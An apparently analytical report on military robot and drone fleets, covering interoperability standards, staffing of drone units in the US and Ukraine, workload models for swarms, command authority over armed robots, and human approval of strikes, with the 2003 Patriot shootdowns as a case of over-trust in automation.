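Robots from different makers can pass a target to one another only if they use the same message format or have software that translates between their formats. A force with 12 types of vehicle and five control systems would need 60 translators to connect every type to every system separately. With a common standard, it would need only 17 connections, one for each vehicle type and each control system.

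The standard has to specify units, reference points and clocks as well as the message layout. It may also separate degrees of control. NATO's long-standing standard for drone control distinguishes receiving a drone's pictures, steering its camera, flying it, and launching and landing it, so an operator could steer the camera on another unit's aircraft without flying the aircraft.

Agreeing on a format is easier than agreeing on what an order means. The Pentagon's sample order is to hold position and conserve battery. A ground robot can do both by parking. A quadcopter uses a lot of power to hover, so it has to land or disobey half of the order. A fixed-wing aircraft can only circle, a boat that cuts its engine drifts with the current, and a satellite in low orbit can't stay over a battlefield. Unless somebody decides in advance what each type should do, the software will have to choose.

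The US Air Force is buying the aircraft and autonomy software for its collaborative combat aircraft separately to avoid depending on one supplier (Host, 2026, in *USAF’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*). Anduril and General Atomics won the contracts to build the first aircraft, and six other companies will compete to supply the software (Novelly, 2026, in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). In principle, the Air Force can then replace poor software without replacing the aircraft.

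Demonstrations show that a control system can command robots built by another maker. Seapower magazine reported that the Navy used Lockheed Martin software at a control station in Maryland to command a General Atomics jet drone through low-orbit satellites. In Portugal, naval engineers ran several uncrewed boats through a control system owned by the US government, according to DVIDS's *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*. Government ownership matters because a force that rents its control system from a robot maker may find it awkward to add a competitor's robots.

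As early as 2017, the Naval Postgraduate School tested a network that controlled air, surface and underwater vehicles during an exercise on San Clemente Island, off California. The Navy has since developed software that plans such missions by simulating different combinations of vehicles and sensors, as described in Seapower's *Navy Successfully Demonstrates Swarm Mission Planning Tech* (2025). These projects are evidence that different machines can work through one system, but they don't establish how many machines one person can direct.

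Organisational divisions can also hinder mixed fleets. Under the Department of War's July memo, the new manager for uncrewed systems has to coordinate on underwater vehicles with a separate manager for submarines.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The most direct American attempt to put a mixed fleet under one person is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a software competition that DIU and its partners launched on 13 January 2026. The software must accept speech, text and touch, and work with vehicles of any make. The competition offers up to $100 million in prizes, and companies had until 25 January to apply. It runs in "sprints" of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated.

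Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, with harder stages to follow over six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The guidance also required the software to work when contact is intermittent and to show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is demanding for a mixed fleet because losing contact can mean something different for each type of vehicle. A ground robot may be behind a hill, an underwater vehicle may be working normally, and a satellite may be due back in an hour, so a display that marked all three as "out of contact" would be accurate but of almost no use to the operator.

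The department has published little about who is taking part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon had selected two defence companies working with OpenAI, whose technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing. Several defence officials wanted generative AI to translate commands but not control the drones' behaviour (The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*). Even translation involves judgement when an order such as "hold position" means something different for each type of vehicle.

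On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced. The announcement, relayed by Newsroom America, described an evaluation of whether operators could task, manage and understand different types of vehicle in complex surroundings. The work had by then run several months past its original six-month schedule, and the results were still to come.

Neither the announcement nor the launch notice gave the number of vehicles. The department also has not published how many vehicles came from each domain, where the tests took place, how often the software misunderstood an order, how busy the operators were or whether anyone cut the links. The one clear count from that period comes from a separate experiment, Swarm Forge, held five days before the launch. Breaking Defense reported that one person chose the targets and four drones, all of them aircraft, struck three simulated tanks,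 with one drone leading and three following.

When the results appear, the total number of vehicles per operator will not be enough to judge workload, which also depends on the mix of vehicles. Suppose the department reports that one operator directed 40 vehicles. Based on the shares from the example fleet, 36 aircraft and four ground robots would take up 76% of that person's time, while four aircraft and 36 ground robots would need the full attention of 3.6 people.

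## How many people real fleets need

An operator who directs 40 vehicles may need dozens of other people to keep them running. James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Maggie Harris write in a Modern War Institute article that as machines become more autonomous, one person can direct a drone swarm or several ground robots. The trials at Fort Campbell support this only for giving orders, since the operator who directed 174 robots there had about a dozen colleagues.

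The claim that robots save people can mean either that a force needs fewer people or that fewer of its people are in danger. The evidence for the second meaning is much stronger.

### A hundred people for one patrol

The best staffing figures are for the Predator and the Reaper, large drones that the US Air Force flies by satellite link. CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief by Todd Harrison, counts the people in a typical "combat line", which has four aircraft and keeps at least one of them over a target area day and night.

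| | Control station | Forward airfield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Sensor operators | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Everyone else, mostly maintainers | 29 | 53 | 82 |
| Total | 49 | 59 | 108 |

The control station needs ten pilots because a flight can last 16 hours or more and crews have to rest. The airfield needs its own pilots because a signal takes more than half a second to travel to the aircraft and back by satellite, which is too slow for landing by hand. At least two pilots and two sensor operators are therefore on duty at all times to keep one aircraft in place.

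The line has 27 people per aircraft owned but 108 per aircraft on patrol, and the two ratios are easy to confuse. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 RUSI guest commentary by Richard Drake, gives up to 150 to 200 people for "each" older drone, which makes more sense as a figure for a continuous patrol. Developments Today reports that David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, and the scholar Isaac Flanagan put a Predator patrol at nearly 150 people.

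These higher totals may include the analysts who study the pictures. CSIS leaves them out because, as Harrison explains, the same camera on a crewed aircraft would produce just as many pictures. Leaving them out is fair when comparing crewed aircraft with drones, but a force that adds a hundred cameras still needs people or software to examine what they record.

If software did all the flying and camera work, the line would no longer need its 26 pilots and sensor operators, but it would still need the other 82 people. A workforce of 108 could then keep up only about 1.3 patrols instead of one. Automatic take-off and landing, which the US Army already uses, would by itself save only the six pilots and sensor operators at the airfield.

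How drones compare with crewed aircraft on personnel cost depends on whether it is measured per aircraft or per flying hour. CSIS found that a Reaper had about the same annual personnel cost as an F-22 fighter, and a Predator about the same as an F-16. Crewed reconnaissance aircraft such as the E-3 cost considerably more. The drones do best per flying hour because they fly so much. Reapers peaked at almost 1,500 hours per aircraft a year, while most crewed reconnaissance aircraft flew between 400 and 800.

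The Air Force used this advantage to fly more surveillance rather than to reduce its staff. Commanders had wanted far more surveillance than they could get, so they used the extra hours and asked for more. U-2 spy planes kept flying about 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year even as the Global Hawk, a drone with many of the same abilities, reached more than 32,000. By fiscal year 2017, Predators and Reapers were flying 385,000 hours a year, roughly six times as many as all crewed reconnaissance aircraft combined.

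General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped pay for the brief, so the favourable cost figures call for some caution. The funding gives little reason to doubt the finding that the company's aircraft had not reduced the number of people needed.

### A crew for every attack drone

Ukraine's small attack drones need far less maintenance than a Reaper because most fly only once. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies using video goggles. CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* describes the basic arrangement as one pilot per drone with a small support team.

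RSI Europe, a drone company that also trains crews, lists three core jobs in a drone team. The pilot flies the drone. The navigator leads the team and often watches a second video feed from a reconnaissance drone to guide the pilot to the target. An explosives engineer attaches the charge and checks the connections, which is often the most dangerous job because the engineer has to leave cover. A drone that relays the radio signal needs its own pilot, and a team that moves around needs a driver.

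The company's analyst, Liudvikas Jaškūnas, says that until swarm technology matures, flying six of these drones at once requires six complete teams. Adding a reconnaissance crew of two or three brings the total to at least 20 people, or up to 33 if every team also has a relay pilot and a driver. That is between three and six people per drone in the air. Smaller teams are possible, but they work more slowly and make more mistakes.

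Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, tells visiting American generals that "a whole machine must work behind" each pilot. DroneXL (2026) reports that he counts 15 functions in his organisation, including surveillance, jamming, mine-laying and making explosives. His list can't be converted directly into a number of people per drone, because mine-laying is a mission in itself and not support for pilots.

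A team that launches long-range drones at Russia told NPR that setting up a launch once took half a day, and its commander now compares it to a Formula 1 pit stop (Michigan Public (2026)). The comparison also fits the staffing, since a pit stop is quick partly because about twenty people work on one car.

Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre. Somebody has to unpack, test and arm each drone, and the 2025 figure works out to over 6,500 a day. LSE IDEAS (2026) expected Ukraine to make seven million drones in 2026, or about 19,000 a day.

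Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported more than 304,000 drone missions in November 2025, with 81,500 targets destroyed or damaged (Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025)). That is nearly four missions per target. Many of the missions will have been reconnaissance, so the ratio is not a hit rate, but it shows how much flying and preparation goes into each strike.

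### Fewer people in danger

Ground robots provide the clearest evidence that robots can keep people out of danger. Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian unit of armed ground robots. He said that destroying a dugout and the infantry inside it used to take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sent two explosive robots instead. In 2025 his soldiers held a position for 45 days with one robot carrying a machine gun.

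The unit claims to have saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained that this means robots replaced 6,000 people on missions, so the total counts a soldier again each time a robot goes in that soldier's place. Most of those soldiers would probably have survived most of those missions. The total is also hard to reproduce, because the unit reports a little over 400 strikes, and even at eight soldiers per strike that comes to about 3,200.

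The robots still removed a large number of people from very dangerous work, but the figure doesn't count the people who operated, armed and repaired them from further back. A unit could send two robots instead of eight soldiers and need eight people to support the robots. That would still be an excellent trade if those eight were much safer than the soldiers would have been.

### Group control in combat

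Ukraine has begun using fewer pilots per drone, starting with the parts of a flight where little happens. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in August 2026 that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The drones' targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Software plans the routes, and the pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

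Fan-out explains why this works. If a bomber flies by itself for 50 minutes and then needs a pilot for five minutes, one pilot could in theory handle 11 bombers. Five bombers would take up 25 minutes of the pilot's time in every 55. But they have to arrive one after another, because if all five reached the target together, the last would wait 20 minutes within range of enemy fire.

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) described a similar system for carrying supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one at a time and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes.

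The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the software regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry did not publish the number of deliveries, drones per operator or people on the team. The doubling is encouraging but doesn't show how much labour the software saved, because the battalion might also have had more drones or better weather that month.

The Ukrainian company Swarmer gives the drones themselves more to decide. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how its software works in combat:

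1. The operator marks an area to search.
2. One drone scouts the area, identifies a target and plots a route.
3. The operator orders the attack.
4. The other drones settle the order in which they attack and when each releases its bombs. They can change the plan if, for example, one has a low battery.

An officer who had used the system more than 100 times said his unit usually flew three drones. Other units had flown up to eight. The company had tested 25 and was preparing to test 100.

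| System | Drones per mission | People directing them | Left to software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | 1 | Routes | Lining up each strike |
| Front-line deliveries | Not published | 1 operator; team size not published | Routes, avoiding collisions | Choosing the area, flying the last minutes |
| Swarmer strikes | Usually 3, up to 8 | 3 | Finding targets, order and timing of attacks | Choosing the area, ordering the attack |

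Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, 2025) that the software cuts the crew from nine people to three: a mission planner, a navigator and a drone operator. With three drones, that is still only one drone per person. The same crew would have 2.7 drones per person with eight drones and 8.3 with 25. The three jobs don't include loading the bombers, each of which can carry 25 small bombs.

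Kupriienko also said that front-line soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, and Swarmer later put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions. Neither figure separates group attacks from single-drone flights, so it is hard to tell from them how common swarms are.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* refers to Ukraine's "lack of battlefield swarming", using "swarming" to mean groups of drones responding to new situations with a collective intelligence. Swarmer's groups of three and eight drones coordinate, so they count as small swarms under a looser definition. But they are far short of the hundred drones that advocates of high ratios have in mind, and at one stage even these small groups overloaded their network by exchanging too much information.

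Price is another limit. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the drone software company Sine Engineering, estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press. A night-capable FPV drone flown by a pilot costs about $700, so the swarm drone breaks even on price if it does the work of three or four piloted ones. Sine Engineering argues that an automated drone can replace up to ten on hard missions, although it sells the automation.

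### China's one soldier and 200 drones

Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. The footage showed tests by the military's National University of Defense Technology. These tests are best treated as developer's demonstrations, like the American ones at Fort Campbell, not as evidence of how a unit in service operates.

In March the same broadcaster showed another demonstration, this time of Atlas, a system in which one command vehicle can control up to 96 drones and each launch vehicle carries 48. The command vehicle may hold several people, and launching 96 drones takes two launch vehicles with their own crews. If the system also needs one support vehicle and each of the four vehicles has a crew of three, 12 people handle 96 drones, or eight drones each. The crew size is an assumption, but any realistic figure gives far fewer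 than 96 drones per person.

Neither broadcast shows how many people a Chinese unit would need to recover the drones, repair them and launch them again the next day. If the drones are one-way weapons, the unit has none to recover but needs another 96 for its next attack.

### What peacetime fleets have that armies lack

Driverless taxis have reached much higher ratios in daily service. Waymo's figures from earlier in 2026 work out at about 43 cars per remote assistant on duty. This excludes the people who clean and charge the cars or collect those that break down. Three things help to explain why the ratio is so high.

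Roads make self-driving easier because they have a hard surface, marked lanes and rules that most other drivers follow, and a city usually has good mobile coverage. Ground robots at the front drive on cratered dirt tracks without markings. Oleh Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes such robots, pointed out that Tesla needed ten years to make its autopilot work on ordinary roads. According to Euromaidan Press, DevDroid's robots drive themselves only across short stretches where they lose their link, and then an operator takes over again.

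Waymo maps a city in advance, so its cars start each trip with a record of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. When something has changed, the car can slow down or stop and request help. An army may have good maps of a valley before a battle, but shelling can make them wrong within an hour, and stopping to request help is dangerous.

The absence of an enemy probably matters most. Nobody jams a taxi's connection or digs a ditch across its route, and taxis mostly fail one at a time. An exception occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, so many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at about the same time, and some stopped and blocked traffic. A tow truck can also collect a stranded taxi, whereas recovering a stranded robot at the front may put several people at risk.

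Delivery drones avoid roads. They usually fly from a fixed base with chargers, along routes the company has checked, and lower a light parcel at an address it has approved. One pilot can monitor many such flights because very little should happen during them. Somebody at the base still has to pack and load each parcel, so the number of drones per pilot is a poor measure of the number per employee.

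Ukraine's front-line deliveries are the nearest military equivalent. Software handles the long flight in much the same way, but a person flies the last few minutes because a soldier in a trench has no surveyed delivery spot and may have moved since asking for supplies.

### Keeping 100 drones in the air

Charging, loading and losses all add work each time a drone flies, which makes the length of a flight surprisingly important. Suppose a unit has to keep 100 reusable drones in the air around the clock, under these assumptions:

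- Each flight lasts 30 minutes, followed by 10 minutes on the ground.
- Checking a drone, changing its battery and loading it takes six minutes of one person's time.
- One flight in 20 ends with damage that takes a technician an hour to repair.
- One drone in 50 does not come back, and preparing its replacement takes half an hour.
- One operator directs 20 drones.

The unit has to launch 200 flights an hour. Handling those flights takes 20 person-hours, so 20 people have to be doing it at any moment. Ten more repair the ten drones that come back damaged each hour, and two prepare the four replacements. With five operators, 37 people are on duty, or one for every 2.7 drones in the air.

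In general, the number of people on duty is

*N* / *k* + (*N* / *T*) × (*h* + *d* × *r* + *l* × *p*)

where *N* is the number of drones in the air, *k* the number per operator and *T* the length of a flight in hours. The handling time per flight is *h*. A share *d* of flights end in damage that takes *r* hours to repair, and a share *l* end in a loss that takes *p* hours to replace.

Each row of the table changes the starting case in one way.

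| Case | Operators | Handling | Repair | Replacement | People on duty | Drones in the air per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 37 | 2.7 |
| One operator for all 100 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 3.0 |
| Automatic charging, nothing to load | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 17 | 5.9 |
| Two-hour flights | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 7.7 |
| One drone in five lost per flight | 5 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 1.8 |
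| Every drone used once | 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 0.8 |

Letting one operator direct five times as many drones would be a considerable technical achievement, and it would reduce the number of people needed from 37 to 33. Flying for two hours instead of half an hour would reduce it to 13, if the longer flights don't lead to more damage or losses per flight. Software that then let a single operator direct all the drones would be more valuable, because it would save four people out of 13 rather than 37. Nine people could then keep 100 drones in the air, or about 11 drones each.

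In the starting case, three shifts require 111 people, not counting cooks, guards, drivers or anyone on leave. The unit also needs about 143 drones, because 33 are on the ground between flights and ten are under repair. It loses 96 a day. If it keeps a week's replacements in stock, it owns 815 drones and can report a force ratio of about seven drones per person, although it has fewer drones in the air than people.

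Charging takes equipment as well as people. If a battery needs an hour to charge, 200 are charging at any time. Even small batteries of 100 watt-hours each would together draw at least 20 kilowatts. That requires a generator, which somebody has to refuel and an enemy may hear or see.

Automatic charging stations would remove the need to change batteries, but a drone that charges for an hour after each half-hour flight is out of use two-thirds of the time. The unit would therefore need about 300 drones in rotation instead of 133. That may be worthwhile if drones are cheap and people are scarce. Charging stations suit scouts better than bombers, because someone still has to load the bombers.

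In the last row, a unit that kept 100 one-way drones in the air continuously would use up 4,800 a day, nearly three-quarters of what all of Ukraine's forces used on an average day in 2025. Units are unlikely to fight like this. They would prepare such drones over hours or days and launch them in a burst when they had targets, so putting a hundred in the air for half an hour is much easier than keeping a hundred there all day.

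### The jobs that shrink and the jobs that grow

Automation is reducing the work of flying. Software already handles long transits and route planning, and CSIS expects that simpler controls could let one person be both pilot and sensor operator. Training may also get shorter. Each operator of a traditional remotely piloted weapon needs three to four weeks of training, according to RUSI's commentary, but Swarmer's founder hopes that ordinary soldiers will be able to direct his swarms.

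LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and ability to adapt. If that is even roughly right, a force that stops training pilots may do well until the enemy does something the software can't handle.

Handling and repair work grows with the number of flights, and automation can add to it. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. Somebody then has to look after the ground robot as well as the drone. Harrison nevertheless thinks artificial intelligence may be more useful in the near term for maintenance, such as predicting which parts are about to fail, than for operating the vehicles.

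The work of examining pictures and judging targets grows with how much the robots find. Software can discard empty images, so a fleet may need many fewer analysts. But a larger fleet also finds more vehicles that might be targets, and these take a person longest to judge.

The work of updating robots depends more on the number of models than on the number of robots. Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, whom Drake quotes, wrote in 2024 that drones need changes to their software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep up with an enemy's countermeasures. A force with 1,000 identical drones can develop one update and copy it, while a force with ten models may have to develop and test ten. This is a disadvantage of mixed squads. Molloy reports that Ukrainian industry has begun to standardise its designs to avoid a "zoo of drones".

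A force can avoid most repairs by using each cheap drone only once, but this moves much of the work to factories. More than 500 Ukrainian companies were together making 4.5 million FPV drones a year in 2025. Their workers are safer than soldiers at the front and aren't counted in any unit's force ratio, but a country at war has to draw them from the same population as its soldiers.

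## Command authority and responsibility for the use of force

Commanders decide what attack drones may strike, and they delegate parts of that authority to subordinates and, increasingly, to software. As the number of armed robots per person rises, one order can lead to more strikes, so it matters more what the order permits and who gave it.

### From an order to a strike

UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes several kinds of order. A person can give a swarm a general goal, send it a specific plan or select a behaviour from a library stored on each robot. In every case, limits such as area and time also restrict what the swarm does. An order to armed robots might look like this:

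| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | Protect a convoy that will cross the bridge at 11:00 |
| Area | Between the river and the railway, at least 500 metres from the village |
| Time | 10:30 to 10:50 |
| Permitted targets | One type of rocket launcher |
| Limits | At most five strikes, and none with a civilian vehicle within 200 metres |
| Power to stop | The commander, the deputy or the observer at the bridge |

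Software can turn most of these parts into tests. Before firing, a robot checks the target's position and type, the time, the number of strikes left and whether anyone has ordered a stop. If any test fails, it holds fire.

Intent is harder to test. If the convoy turns back at 10:35, the reason for the strikes is gone, but the permission lasts another 15 minutes. A lieutenant would probably ask whether to go ahead, but a robot would carry on unless someone had programmed it to link the permission to the convoy's movements.

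The swarm could also exceed its limit of five strikes if robots lose contact with each other, because they can't keep a shared count. Two separated groups could make five strikes each. One solution is to give five robots an electronic permission for one strike each and program the others not to fire. If the enemy destroys a robot that holds a permission, the swarm loses that strike, but this is safer than exceeding the limit.

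Each level of command should be able to narrow the permission it receives but not widen it. If a brigade permits attacks on launchers throughout a valley, a company commander can exclude the eastern half but can't add lorries as targets.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, proposes similar limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that either people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. An expiry time matters because a stop order can't reach a robot whose link has failed.

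### Local leaders or a robotics commander

An army can give each unit its own swarm, commanded by that unit's leader, or place all the robots under a specialist. A local leader is more likely to know where friendly soldiers are and which houses still have people in them. A specialist knows the robots better and can concentrate them where they are most useful.

Suppose a battalion has 100 robots and five companies, and each company urgently needs 50 robots a fifth of the time. If the robots are divided equally, each company has 20 and never gets the 50 it needs. If emergencies are independent, a single commander who controls all 100 can meet every request about 94% of the time, when no more than two companies need help at once. But if an enemy attacks all five companies together, the shared pool provides only 20 robots each, and if the enemy also jams the link to the robotics commander, the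 companies may get none.

In February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US chief of naval operations, suggested that the Navy create a commander for robotic and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) reported that this commander could first join the staff of a strike group, typically an aircraft carrier and its escorts. A strike group already has separate commanders for strikes, air and missile defence, sea combat and information warfare. The new commander would direct "packages" of robots across domains that the Navy now organises separately.

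Caudle said the Navy was "not there yet", and the proposal left unclear who would command the armed robot boats if an enemy ship approached, since both the sea combat commander and the robotics commander would have a claim to them. Caudle also said the new officer would both command robots and advise the strike group's commander, which are quite different jobs.

The proposal makes most sense for an operation such as "hellscape", a concept for using swarms in the air, on the surface and underwater to stop a Chinese invasion fleet from crossing the Taiwan Strait. All the swarms would attack the same fleet, so separate commanders could easily waste weapons on the same ships. The Australian Naval Institute's *Managing the US robotic fleet* (2026) describes hellscape as a possible template. It also reports that people in a cockpit, on a ship or ashore would at first direct the Navy's drone wingmen,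 so a specialist might not command every robot.

GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the Navy's requirements, funding and purchasing were still mostly divided by domain, and that unclear responsibilities caused confusion. The findings date from March 2025, and the Navy has since put robot purchasing under one office. The audit covered acquiring robots, not commanding them in battle, but boats and aircraft that different offices bought will probably be harder to direct together.

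In September the Navy opened a centre to write doctrine and tactics for robots and to develop advanced training, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026). The centre prepares sailors to use robots but does not settle who should command the robots in a strike group.

Officers' shared beliefs may matter as much as the formal command structure. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one civilian expert about working with autonomous machines. They argue that an army's shared beliefs affect how much its officers value a technology and how hard it is to adopt. In 1940 French tanks were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations, so they dismissed armoured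 manoeuvre. A robotics commander could have a similar problem if other officers don't trust the robots enough to ask for them.

As a compromise, a specialist unit can train with the robots, repair and allocate them, and then hand a swarm to a local leader for a set area and time. This lets the person who best knows the ground decide on attacks, but it depends on a clear transfer of authority.

### Two orders for one swarm

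Suppose that at 10:00 Company A orders a swarm to hold fire east of a river because Company A's scouts have just crossed it. At 10:05 Company B, which doesn't know about the scouts, orders the same swarm to strike any launcher within three kilometres of a bridge over the river. Part of that area is on the east bank.

If the robots follow the newest order, they may fire among Company A's scouts. If they follow the stricter order, the scouts are safer, but Company B may wrongly assume that the swarm is dealing with the launchers on the east bank. If jamming lets some robots receive only one of the orders, some may follow one order while the rest follow the other. Rank can't settle the conflict when both company commanders are captains.

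A better rule treats tasks and prohibitions differently. Two tasks can compete for the same robots, so one person has to set the priorities, but prohibitions can accumulate no matter who issued them. Permission to strike should expire by default, while a no-fire area should last until someone with the authority to lift it does so. A forgotten no-fire area could shelter the enemy, so robots need to report why they held fire. Company B could then call Company A to resolve the problem.

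Handing over a swarm also takes several steps. Company A releases the robots, Company B accepts them, and each robot confirms its new commander. If only 93 of 100 confirm, Company B should plan with 93. The other seven should hold fire until someone re-establishes contact, because each company might think the other is supervising them.

### Twelve seconds per target

Even with one clear commander, a large armed swarm can require more decisions than a person can consider properly. If each of 100 armed robots proposes a target every 20 minutes, one person has to judge 300 proposals an hour, or one every 12 seconds. With ten robots, the person has 120 seconds for each proposal.

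Those times assume that proposals arrive evenly and that the approver never pauses. If the approver should be busy at most 70% of the time, the limits fall to about eight seconds with 100 robots and 84 seconds with ten.

Twelve seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but it is rarely enough to find out whether a lorry belongs to the army, who is in the building next to it and whether another unit has already attacked it. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the approver receives 15 wrong proposals an hour. An approver who catches 80% of them lets three wrong strikes through each hour, and a rushed approver who catches only 30% lets through ten or eleven.

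Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-assisted targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds across a whole campaign with a large staff. The swarm in the example would produce 1,000 proposals in three hours and 20 minutes.

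Maven was not commanding a swarm, and the number of strikes does not show how carefully people reviewed them. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

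Adding approvers is the most obvious remedy. The table shows how many people must be on duty to judge 300 proposals an hour.

| Time to judge each proposal | Approvers if always busy | Approvers if busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 15 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 36 |

At two minutes per proposal, there are fewer than seven armed robots per approver, and round-the-clock operation takes 45 approvers. The approvers also have to coordinate, because two of them might each accept a strike on the same vehicle, or on neighbouring vehicles, without realising how much harm the strikes would do together.

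Software can reduce the load by merging duplicate proposals. If three robots report each vehicle on average, 300 proposals an hour describe only 100 vehicles, and one person has 36 seconds for each. The calculation assumes that the robots can keep attacking. If the approver accepted every proposal, a hundred one-way drones would be used up in 20 minutes, so sustaining 300 proposals an hour requires either reusable robots or many rejections.

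Another remedy is to approve an area and a class of target in advance. A commander could spend half an hour deciding whether to let robots attack a certain type of launcher in a certain valley, and that one decision might cover dozens of strikes. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) objects that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

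The risk of approving targets by class depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for launchers. In a valley with five launchers and ten lorries, it will select an average of 4.5 launchers and 0.1 lorries, so about 2% of its targets will be wrong. With 400 lorries, it will select an average of four, and about 47% of its targets will be wrong. Approval by class is therefore much easier to defend for warships at sea or radars in a desert than for lorries near a town.

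Another remedy is to arm only a small share of the robots. If ten of the 100 carry weapons and only those ten propose targets, the approver again has 120 seconds for each proposal. If the 90 scouts also propose targets, the number of proposals doesn't fall, but there are far fewer weapons than proposals, so the approver can examine the most important targets and leave the rest. This seems the most promising remedy, because it keeps most of the benefit of a large swarm without requiring many approvers or a broad permission to attack.

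### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

More time to decide doesn't help much if people have learned to trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people while operating Patriot, an air-defence system that automatically tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the approver with 100 robots has. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not trained them well to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado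 as its course changed.

The board found other causes as well. The criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. They were responsible for catching the machine's mistake but relied mostly on the machine for information.

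On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Commanders ordered the launchers to be ready but had not decided to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 had also fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking it, damaging the radar but killing nobody.

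In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriot faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

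With so many friendly flights, even a very small error rate can be disastrous. A system that wrongly attacked one in 20,000 flights would cause about two shootdowns in 41,000. An armed swarm searching a city would have a similar problem, because nearly everything it detected would be civilian.

The Patriot cases suggest that human supervisors need independent information, practice with the machine's mistakes and a clear understanding of what each mode allows the weapon to do. All three would be harder to provide for someone supervising a hundred robots.

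### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, does not limit how many robots one person may command. Its main rules on attacks apply to any weapon and bind states and people, not machines.

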